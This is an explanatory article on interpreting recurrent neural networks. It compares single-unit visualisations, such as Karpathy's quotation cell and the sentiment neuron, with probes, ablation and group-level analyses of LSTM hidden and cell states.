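# Single units and groups of units in recurrent networks: what visualising each can and cannot explain

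## What is there to visualise inside a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a text or a recording, one item at a time, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. This vector, called the hidden state, holds the information the network has kept from earlier items. Engineers have used recurrent networks for speech recognition, translation, handwriting and text generation, very often in a variant called long short-term memory (LSTM). Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and the numbers in the hidden state come to represent whatever information helps, without anyone specifying it.

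Researchers have taken two approaches to studying what a trained network stores in its state. Some plot a single number from the state along a text and look for a pattern. They occasionally find a clear one, such as a number that stays high while the text is inside quotation marks. Others study many numbers together because they suspect that most of what the network stores does not show in any one of them.

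### From one step to the next

Take a language model, a network that predicts the next word or character of a text. Each character enters as a vector $x_t$, where $t$ counts the steps. When Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character models on *War and Peace*, that vector had 87 entries, one for each character in the book's vocabulary, with a 1 for the current character and 0 everywhere else. The simplest recurrent network then computes

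$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights that stay the same at every step, and tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Most versions also add a constant called the bias, which is omitted here. To make its prediction, the network multiplies $h_t$ by another matrix and converts the result into a probability for each possible next character. Each hidden state is computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, so every prediction can in principle depend on the whole text so far.

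In practice a value is hard to preserve, because it passes through $U$ and tanh at every step. Suppose a unit feeds only into itself, with weight 1, and starts at 0.9. With no further input it falls to 0.72, then 0.61, then 0.55. A larger weight can keep the unit at a high value, but later characters can still disturb it. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes this as a conflict in which training pushes the same input weight in opposite directions, to let one item in and to keep later items out.

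They also described how the training signal can fade. The error at a late step travels back to the early step that caused it, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the unit's squashing function. For the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, that product stays below 1 whenever the weight is smaller than 4. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 0.00003 of the signal after a hundred steps, which is too little to learn from.

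### Gates and the cell state

The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and surrounds it with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that controls how much a unit takes in, keeps or passes on. In the form that Karpathy and most later researchers use, the equations are

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})$$

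$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each unit has its own gates. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate values, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of each enters the cell state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of the old cell value that stays, so despite its name, a forget gate at 1 keeps everything. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the stored value passes into the hidden state.

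The 1997 design had no forget gate. Each cell fed back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, which let error signals travel backwards without shrinking and the network bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. But on long streams of input with no marked end, stored values could grow without limit. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself. Other versions differ in small ways. In *Depth-Gated LSTM* (2015), for instance, the gates also take the cell state as input. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative, has no separate cell state.

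The cell state passes from step to step without any matrix multiplication, and only the gates change it (*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences*, 2021). Each unit's cell value is its own previous value, scaled, plus something new. The hidden state goes through the $U$ matrices at the next step and feeds the gates of every unit, and the network also uses it for its prediction. A unit can hold a value in its cell state for a long time while a closed output gate keeps that value out of the hidden state, so a plot of the hidden state alone would miss it. This may be partly why *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting both hidden and cell states, found cell states easier to work with.

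### One unit by hand

The example below uses one LSTM unit in a character model that reads a line of dialogue, the word "No" in quotation marks. The gate values are invented, but a trained network could produce them. The cell starts at 0.

| | Step 1: reads the opening mark | Step 2: reads "N" | Step 3: reads "o" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Candidate | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.50 |
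| Forget gate | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Output gate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Cell state** | **0.855** | **0.834** | **0.836** |
| **Hidden state** | **0.03** | **0.03** | **0.65** |

At step 1 the input gate is open and the unit writes 0.50 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 to its cell. At step 2 the candidate is −0.60, which would greatly reduce the stored value if added in full. But the input gate is nearly shut and the forget gate is near 1, so the cell holds 0.99 × 0.855 + 0.02 × (−0.60) = 0.834. At step 3 the output gate opens and the unit releases 0.95 × tanh(0.836) = 0.65 into the hidden state, when the network has to predict whether a closing mark comes next. If the closing mark does come, a forget gate of 0.05 at step 4 cuts the cell to about 0.04, so the unit can track the next quotation.

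A forget gate has to be very close to 1 for a unit to keep a value over many steps. With no new input, a gate of 0.99 halves the stored value in about 69 steps, while a gate of 0.9 leaves only 12 per cent of it after 20. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate in their networks was above 0.9, and found several units whose forget gates stayed above it almost all the time. They called these units "nearly perfect integrators" because they add up their inputs and lose very little.

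The example does not show that even a unit with a perfectly clean plot depends on other units. All four of the numbers that drive the unit are computed from $x_t$ and the whole previous hidden state, so other units help to set when it writes, holds and releases.

### The table of activations

Recording a recurrent network's state at every step as it processes a text produces a table with one column per time step and one row per unit. The cell-state line in the worked example is three columns of one such row. Real tables are large. The biggest single-layer LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained had 512 units, and their test text had about 300,000 characters, which gives about 154 million numbers for the cell state alone.

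Every method in this field starts from that table or a part of it. A single-unit picture takes one row and draws it along the text, as a line or as a colour behind each character. A group analysis takes many rows together. One can also colour the entire table as a heat map, but Strobelt and colleagues warn that a heat map makes neighbouring rows look related when their order means nothing. (Shuffle the units, rearrange the weights to match, and the network computes exactly what it did before.)

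A *unit*, or neuron, is one coordinate of the state vector, and so one row. Terminology varies between papers. Karpathy calls units of the cell state "cells", and Strobelt's team uses "hidden state" for a single coordinate of either vector. A *group of units* is a set of units, or a pattern of activity across them, studied together. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$, treated as a single quantity. It gives a new row computed from the existing ones. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

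A small invented table shows why it is useful to look at directions. In it, the network reads four characters, two inside a quotation and two after it.

| | Step 1 (inside) | Step 2 (inside) | Step 3 (outside) | Step 4 (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Unit B | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| A − B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

No cut-off on unit A separates inside from outside, since 0.3 lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and the same is true of unit B. Someone who plotted either row alone would conclude that the unit was unrelated to quotations. Yet the direction A − B separates the two cases perfectly. The sum A + B alternates between high and low (1.2, −0.2, 1.0, −0.4), so the same two units can also carry a second, unrelated signal.

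This is a *distributed code*, in which a piece of information is spread over many units (here just two), each of which may also carry other information. In a *local code*, one unit or very few carry the information. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) draws much the same contrast between "group neurons" and "focused neurons". The difference is a matter of degree, and the paper reports that in LSTM translation models the months of the year and the articles took up few units, while nouns took up many. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already remarked that a single LSTM cell is poorly suited to storing a distributed input, and proposed blocks of cells that share their gates. The superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks go further and represent more signals than they have units, is a question for later.

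### Three claims and their tests

"This unit tracks quotations" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

Saying that a unit tracks quotations can mean that its activity is high inside them and low outside. A plot is enough to suggest this, but dialogue in a novel differs from the narration around it in many ways, such as having more question marks and shorter sentences. A unit that followed any of these could look the same over a page or two. Sajjad and colleagues call visual inspection qualitative and subjective, and note that it cannot cover a whole network and is poor at finding groups of units. However, it is the only one of the three tests that can reveal a property nobody had thought to look for.

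The claim can also be that one can *decode* the property from the activity. The test for this is a *probe*, or diagnostic classifier: a small model trained to predict the property from the network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, runs it over labelled text, collects the columns of the table, and fits something like

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that, say, step $t$ lies inside a quotation. The learned weights $w$ are a direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simple case: to find out whether a layer of a translation model carries the language of its input, English or French, nobody can just look at the activation values and tell, so one trains a probe on them and sees whether its error falls. A probe can take a single row as its input or all of them, which makes it a fair way to compare a unit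 with a group.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. One remedy, which he credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that accuracy from the real one. The difference tends to be large for simple linear probes and small for more flexible ones, which is a reason to suspect that a flexible probe has learned the task by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded, since the probe may simply be too weak.

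The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the activity to produce its output. Neither a plot nor a probe can show this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from those models.

To test use, one has to interfere. The commonest way is *ablation*: fix a unit or a group to zero, or to its mean, and see what the network can no longer do. The mean is often the gentler choice, since a unit that normally sits around 0.8 may never be at zero in ordinary running, and the network could then stumble over the strange value and not over the missing information. Researchers can also ablate a direction $w$, by subtracting from the state the part that lies along it:

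$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

When $w$ picks out a single unit, removing the activity along $w$ sets that unit to zero. When $w$ comes from a probe, the procedure is called amnesic probing. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues used it to remove properties such as parts of speech from a language model, and found that high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large loss of performance. An earlier experiment on subject–verb agreement had given more support to the probes. Activation patching, another kind of intervention, copies activity from a run on one text into a run on another. If the output shifts towards what would be right for the first text, the copied activity carries information that the network uses.

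Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance does not prove that the network ignored the removed information, because it may have used a second copy elsewhere. This is a particular worry with single units, and the natural response is to ablate several at once. But a state of 512 units contains 130,816 pairs and far too many larger sets to try one by one, so anyone who wants to ablate a group needs some other way of choosing it first.

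## What do pictures of single units show?

The simplest way to look at a network's state is to show the activation of one unit at a time along a text. Karpathy and colleagues did this with two texts that differ greatly in structure. *War and Peace* is about 3.3 million characters of almost entirely plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, is about 6.2 million characters. Code has strict rules about brackets, comments and indentation, so it is easy to check whether a unit's activation follows one of them.

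### Colouring a text by one cell

They trained LSTMs of several sizes on each text and used the best one for each, with three layers for the novel and two for the code. For a chosen unit, they recorded the cell state at every character, applied tanh, and coloured the character on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. They needed tanh because a cell state has no upper or lower limit, while a colour scale covers a fixed range.

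In some of these pictures the pattern is obvious. One cell starts each line of text at a high value and falls slowly with every character until the line breaks. Another turns on inside quotation marks. In the code, one cell is on inside the parentheses that follow the word `if`, others are on inside comments or strings, and one becomes more active the more deeply a block is indented.

We already knew that an LSTM unit could track quotations, since we can write weights by hand that make it do so. The pictures show that ordinary training on real text can also find such weights, which had been in doubt. Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network on the same novel but compared whole states. In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, they describe the earlier plots as a demonstration that readable cells exist.

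The quotation cell also offers a clue to how such units form. In one example it stays on for about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100, so an error at the closing mark could not have adjusted how the network handled the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then carried over to longer ones. If so, the unit has learned a general procedure (switch on, hold, switch off) rather than a set of typical lengths. A forget gate of 0.99 would leave only about a tenth of the stored value after 230 steps, so the gate must be even closer to 1 unless new input keeps restoring the value.

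### Memory beyond twenty characters

A few coloured passages show little about the whole network, and Karpathy and colleagues added two measurements that do not depend on picking cells. One is the count of gate values in which they found the "nearly perfect integrators". It also covered gates that were nearly shut (below 0.1). No unit had a forget gate that stayed below 0.1, which would have left it with no memory, and no output gate stayed open or shut throughout. Gates in the first layer mostly had middling values, which the team could not explain. These counts show that units can hold values for a long time, but not what the values mean.

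The other measurement compares the LSTMs with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the same few characters in the training text. A 20-gram model, as they use the term, looks at only the last 20 characters. They scored both by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the character that came next, so lower is better. The best LSTM scored 1.082 on the novel against 1.195 for the 20-gram model, and 0.840 against 0.889 on the code. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the LSTM gave the right character in the novel about 12 per cent more probability on (geometric) average. The largest saved networks took up 11 megabytes, and the 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes. The researchers call the LSTM's better scores weak evidence of longer memory, partly because the n-gram model used a smoothing method designed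 for words.

The breakdown by character is more telling. On the novel, Karpathy and colleagues found the LSTM's largest advantages on the line break, the space and the quotation mark. On the code, the top ten included the closing brace, the closing parenthesis and the tab. Lines in the novel's file break about every 70 characters, so predicting a break requires a rough count of the distance from the last one, and the line-length cell holds a count of this kind. (The top ten for the novel also include the digits 7 and 8 and the letter d, for which long memory is no obvious help.)

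"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" looks most closely at the closing brace, because the matching opening brace can be tens or hundreds of characters back. When the opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM barely beat the 20-gram model. At longer distances, the probability the 20-gram model gave the closing brace stayed roughly flat, because the opening brace was outside its context. The LSTM's advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

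So the network as a whole does use the kind of long-range information that the readable cells carry. This makes it more plausible that those cells matter, but it does not show that the advantage comes from them. A network could predict line breaks from a signal spread over fifty units and also contain one cell that clearly tracks line length but contributes very little to the prediction.

### Counting brackets

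With real text, nobody knows in advance what a network should store. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial languages made only of brackets. At each step the network had to predict every character that could legally come next, and a sequence counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

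The simplest of these languages, Dyck-1, consists of balanced parentheses such as `(())()`. To process it, a network only needs to track the current depth, which is the number of parentheses still open. Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6 mix two or six kinds of bracket, each balanced separately, so `([)]` is allowed and the network needs one depth for each kind. Dyck-2 has two kinds that must nest properly. If the next bracket after `([` closes, it must be square, and after `[(` it must be round, even though both strings have one bracket of each kind open. The network therefore has to remember the order of the open brackets as well as their number. Computer scientists would do this with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off.

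The networks trained on sequences of up to 50 characters. The table gives the LSTMs' median accuracy over ten runs, on new sequences of the same lengths and on longer ones of 52 to 100 characters.

| Language | What it requires | Units | Short sequences | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | one depth | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | two depths | 4 | 100% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle-6 | six depths | 8 | 100% | 98.14% |
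| Dyck-2 | order of open brackets | 4 | 31.29% | 0.20% |

When Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of a Shuffle-6 network, six of the eight units each rose and fell with the depth of a different kind of bracket. In some cases they also found units that counted the length of the sequence. They then reduced the network for Dyck-1 to a single unit, and it still learned the language, counting up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one.

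These plots are better evidence than the coloured passages from the novel. The definition of the language determines in advance which quantities a network needs, so there is little room to interpret the plots too generously. The one-unit network also has no other unit that could hold the count.

No clean counter appeared on Dyck-2. The best LSTM reached 48.24 per cent on short sequences and 1.46 per cent on long ones, and the curves of its four units were intricate, with some repeating patterns. Suzgun and colleagues interpret them as a complex counting strategy that does not work. Even when a network this small learns its task, one may be unable to say what each unit does. Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM on the easier task of predicting only the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 sequence. It reached perfect accuracy, but its cell states still showed only "some complex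 form of counting".

### Lists of a unit's strongest inputs

Colouring a passage shows how a unit responds to that one piece of text. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) introduced a method called "top K contexts" for searching a whole collection of texts. The method runs every sentence through the network and stores each unit's activation at each word. For each unit, it then sorts the activations and prints the words around the highest values, typically the top 20.

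Their network had two GRU pathways that read the same image captions, one predicting the next word and the other predicting features of the captioned image. In the image pathway, one unit's list consisted of phrases about electronics, such as "cables on it", and another's was about teddy bears. In the next-word pathway, one unit responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing". This response combines a topic with a grammatical pattern, which someone colouring a few captions could easily miss.

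The method assumes that high activation means importance, as Kádár and colleagues state openly. This is misleading for some units, such as the line-length cell, whose activation is highest at the start of a line and then declines. Its top 20 contexts would all be line beginnings, so a reader of the list would call it a detector of new lines. The list would leave out the lower values, which show the gradual decline that makes the cell useful for predicting the next line break. The list also cannot show how often a unit stays low on phrases of the same kind. If a unit's top 20 phrases are all about teddy bears, other mentions of teddy bears in the captions may still not activate it strongly.

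One analysis by Kádár and colleagues avoids both problems. They divided each unit's activations into 20 bins with equal numbers in each, so that low and middling values counted too, and measured how much information the bin gave about the surrounding words or their grammatical roles. They then took the median over all units in each pathway. Compared with units in the image pathway, those in the next-word pathway were much more closely tied to grammatical roles than to particular words. This result is sounder than any of the lists, but it is an average over units, so it doesn't explain any one of them.

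Another difficulty is that a unit's strongest inputs can suggest different meanings depending on which texts are searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that is not recurrent and reads a whole sentence at once. For one of its units, number 221, the strongest inputs from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The strongest from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date, and the strongest from a collection of novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets.

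To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a unit's list or was a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of the 25 units (80 per cent), but for only 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real in some sense, though each unit averaged about 2.5 different ones across four collections of text. When Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the units with random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, both annotators still found a pattern 82 per cent of the time.

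They explain this by two facts about the model. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. It also places each collection of text in its own region. The percentages may well differ for recurrent networks, but the warning still applies to top K contexts, because the procedure is nearly the same and Kádár and colleagues drew their lists from a single collection of captions, which are short and similar.

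### Cells chosen by eye

Published pictures show the cells that researchers found interesting. Karpathy and colleagues give no rule for choosing them and do not report how many they looked at. Karpathy informally estimated at the time that about 5 per cent of cells had learned something interesting and readable, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512. He mentioned this in passing and did not define "readable", so it is at best a rough guide. Researchers have since reported other readable units, including one that follows the sentiment of reviews and several in networks that read chord sequences, but we cannot tell how common such units are without knowing how many were examined.

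Searching by eye also makes chance matches likely. If a passage contains one long quotation, any unit whose activation happens to rise near the start of the quotation and fall near its end will look like a quotation detector. Someone looking through hundreds of units has a fair chance of finding one. A simple precaution is to form the hypothesis on one passage and check it on many others, ideally with a score for how often the unit is right, which the coloured passages don't include.

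The remaining 95 per cent of cells probably do important work. Karpathy and colleagues compared the errors of their best LSTM on the novel with those of a much smaller one, counting an error whenever the network gave the right character a probability below 0.5. The small network made about 184,000 errors and the large one about 140,000. Of the 44,000 or so errors that the large network avoided, 36,000 could have been fixed by a model using at most the last nine characters. The extra size therefore mostly improved short-range prediction, such as spelling. The cells that make good pictures track long-range structure, so the pictures alone give a lopsided idea of what the network uses its units for.

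And even a cell that passes every check of this kind shows only a correlation.

### Comparing the memory of different networks

Researchers have also used cell plots to argue that one kind of recurrent network remembers better than another. The paper that introduced the Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM sits inside the cell update, plots individual cells to compare it with other designs. Madsen (2019) objects in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* that such a plot depends entirely on which feature the chosen cell captures. If the cell from one network tracks quotations and the cell from the other tracks the letters of the current word, the first cell will hold its value much longer. This difference does not show how far back either network can remember, because each has hundreds of other cells.

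His alternative ignores units and asks how strongly each earlier character affects a given prediction. Let $z_t$ be the network's score for the correct word at step $t$, before conversion into a probability, and $x_s$ the input at an earlier step $s$. The connection between them is the size of the gradient:

$$\text{connectivity}(s, t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s} \right\rVert$$

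A large gradient means that a slight change to the input at step $s$ would change the score a lot. The gradient accounts for every path through the network, so no one has to pick a cell. Madsen colours each earlier character by this value, for a network that predicts the whole current word after each letter.

The GRU and the LSTM had nearly the same overall accuracy (52.01 and 51.40 per cent), with the Nested LSTM behind at 47.10, but the connectivity plots showed clear differences. When the word "grammar" came up for the second time in a passage, the GRU predicted it from one letter, while the other two needed at least four. In another example, the LSTM's prediction of "schools" had connections to almost the entire sentence, yet its suggestions were far off. Madsen takes this to mean that the LSTM could retain distant words without using them well. He then measured accuracy by the number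 of letters available. The GRU did better with few letters and the LSTM with more, which explains why their overall accuracy was so close.

He cautions that the ranking probably depends on the training settings and the task, and that the plots compare networks only on a particular example. Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effects of slight changes. When a forget gate is at 0.99, the logistic function is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01. Replacing a character might close that gate even though the gradient at that character is close to zero. A faint connection on the plot is therefore poor evidence that the character had no effect on the network.

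## Does a readable unit hold the information alone?

Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether their network tracked quotations anywhere besides the quotation cell. Researchers have come closer to testing this for the "sentiment neuron", a unit that follows the sentiment of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suggested that this one unit contained almost everything their network retained about sentiment. Others have since disputed that, and the dispute depends on what it means for a unit to "hold" something.

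### One unit out of 4,096

The network was a language model that read text one byte at a time (in English, a byte is nearly always one character). It was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this type of LSTM, the current input also changes how the previous hidden state affects the gates. Radford and colleagues trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte and without sentiment labels.

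They then ran the network over labelled reviews and recorded the cell state after the last byte, squashed by tanh. On these recordings they trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which minimises

$$-\sum_n \log P(y_n \mid c_n) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4096} |w_j|$$

Here $y_n$ is the label of review $n$, $c_n$ is the recorded state, $w_j$ is the probe's weight on unit $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises the size of every weight, so units that help only a little get a weight of exactly zero. This penalty worked best when labelled examples were scarce, which suggested that few units mattered. Radford and colleagues compared the units' contributions and found that one was clearly larger than the rest.

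A cut-off on that unit correctly labelled 92.30 per cent of the film reviews in the IMDB collection. A probe on all 4,096 units was correct on 92.88 per cent, so adding the other 4,095 units prevented about six mistakes per thousand reviews. The claim that nearly all the information was in one unit is based on this small difference.

I don't think the inference works, because the evidence only shows that the other units add little information about sentiment to what this unit provides. They could still contain most of the same information, just as a second thermometer in a room adds almost nothing to the first.

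The L1 penalty also tends to make one unit stand out. Suppose two units carry the same signal and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is the same for 0.5 on each unit as for 1 on one of them, so a slight difference in noise can give one unit all the weight. A penalty on squared weights is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for the lopsided one, so it spreads the weight. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined the two penalties for this reason when they looked for units that carry linguistic information in LSTMs.

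Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. At +1 the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one negative sample begins "Great little item". They suggest this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They print samples but do not measure how often the reviews had the intended sentiment.

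### What the other units contain

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers on the final cell state of the published network. Each classifier received every unit, every unit except the sentiment neuron, or only the sentiment neuron. SST and MR are collections of short film reviews, CR contains short customer reviews, and the IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

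| Input to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on three of the datasets. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 percentage points, which Donnelly and Roegiest take as a sign that the unit interferes. But the difference is about one review in 900, so I would treat it as no change.

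The unit did worse alone than the original IMDB result suggests. Compared with the classifier that used all units, it lost 0.8 points on IMDB but about three on each of the other datasets. On SST, it made 39 per cent more mistakes. Radford and colleagues had based their claim on IMDB, where the unit comes closest to matching the full state.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times with new random draws. Most of these classifiers scored higher than the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about one in 41 draws would include the sentiment neuron, so its presence can't explain the result.

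However, each of these classifiers took a hundred numbers as input, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If the units' values are normally distributed and their noise is independent, a hundred units that each score only 55 per cent alone can together match the sentiment neuron's 88.52 per cent. Real units are unlikely to be that independent. The experiment shows that information about sentiment is spread widely over the state, but it gives little evidence of how well any other single unit performs alone. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by training a classifier on each unit separately, and report that a few others rivalled the sentiment neuron.

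They also trained a new copy of the network, and a strongly predictive unit appeared again, so the original was no fluke. The new unit was high for negative reviews and low for positive ones. (The sign is arbitrary, since one can reverse it along with the matching weights and leave the network's predictions unchanged.)

### Adding one word to a review

In another test, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. On SST, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final cell values fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, roughly what it would score by calling every review positive. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16 per cent. One extra word barely changed accuracy on the long IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered it to 50.30 per cent, and ten of "Terrible" to 53.17 per cent.

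A classifier trained on the average cell state over the whole review was much steadier. It scored 88.03 per cent on the original SST reviews and 89.13 per cent with "Wonderful" added. Much of the problem therefore comes from reading the state only at the end.

This is less damaging to the claim about the sentiment neuron than it may seem, because Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, which should respond to "Terrible". The sentiment of the current sentence is probably more useful for predicting the next byte than the sentiment of the whole review. But the name "sentiment neuron" suggests something closer to the reviewer's overall opinion, and the classifier could not get a stable reading of that from the whole final state either.

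### Deleting a unit from a classifier and from a network

The unit alone is nearly enough for a classifier on long reviews and somewhat less so on short ones, but the classifier doesn't need it for either. Neither study shows whether the language model itself needs the unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the recorded activations after the network had processed the text. During processing, the neuron worked normally, and its output fed the gates of every other unit at each step. Some of the sentiment information they found in the other 4,095 units may therefore have come through the sentiment neuron. They also retrained the classifier, which allowed it to put weight on units it had previously ignored, but they did not retrain the language model.

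Dalvi and colleagues measured how much difference retraining can make. Their probe for English parts of speech, applied to an LSTM translation model, scored 93.5 per cent with all units.

| Units kept | Same probe, other units set to zero | Probe retrained on these units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The units that the first probe had ranked lowest still contained a great deal of information that a new probe could use. The task is fairly easy for any units that identify the current word, since always guessing a word's most common tag scores 91.6 per cent. Redundancy between units generally makes single units harder to interpret.

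The units that help a probe most are also not always the ones the model relies on. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, altered sets of units in multilingual BERT, which is not recurrent, and found that the two groups partly overlap. Dalvi and colleagues found something similar when they set units to zero inside the running translation model. They first ranked units by how closely each matched a unit in a separately trained copy of the model. Zeroing the top 50, or 2.5 per cent of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Quality fell less when they zeroed units in the order ranked by a linguistic probe than when they used the first ranking.

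Radford and colleagues' generation experiment changes the network while it runs, so it shows that the unit influences the output. But if ten units tracked sentiment together, pushing one of them to an extreme could also tip the text towards praise or complaint. The generated text then reinforces the effect, because once the network has written "waste of time", every other unit can respond to the sentiment in those words.

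A better test would hold the sentiment neuron at its mean while the network reads real reviews, and measure how much worse the network predicts words such as "great" and "awful". One could then remove the best sentiment direction among the other units, first alone and then together with the sentiment neuron. If predictions get much worse only when both are removed, the network can use either one in place of the other. Neither paper reports this experiment.

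### Do selective units matter more?

Donnelly and Roegiest see their results as agreeing with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who asked whether units with a clear preference for one class are more important to a network than others. They measured that preference with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

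where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero and recorded how much the network's loss rose. (Zero was the gentler choice here. Fixing units at their mean did more damage, perhaps because units in these networks are often at zero anyway.)

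A unit's selectivity was a very poor predictor of its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet, there was no sign that selective units mattered more.

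All three networks classified images, and none was recurrent. The index doesn't transfer well to an LSTM either, because it assumes activity is never negative. A sentiment unit that averages +0.8 on positive reviews and −0.8 on negative ones would make the denominator zero. Morcos and colleagues also say that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result may not hold for other features. Their paper is a good reason not to assume that a readable unit is important, but it is weak evidence about the sentiment neuron.

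Average performance can also understate a unit's importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy only went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Across the network, removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. The same could easily happen with the sentiment neuron, since most bytes in a review have little to do with sentiment and an average over all of them could hide a large effect on a few words.

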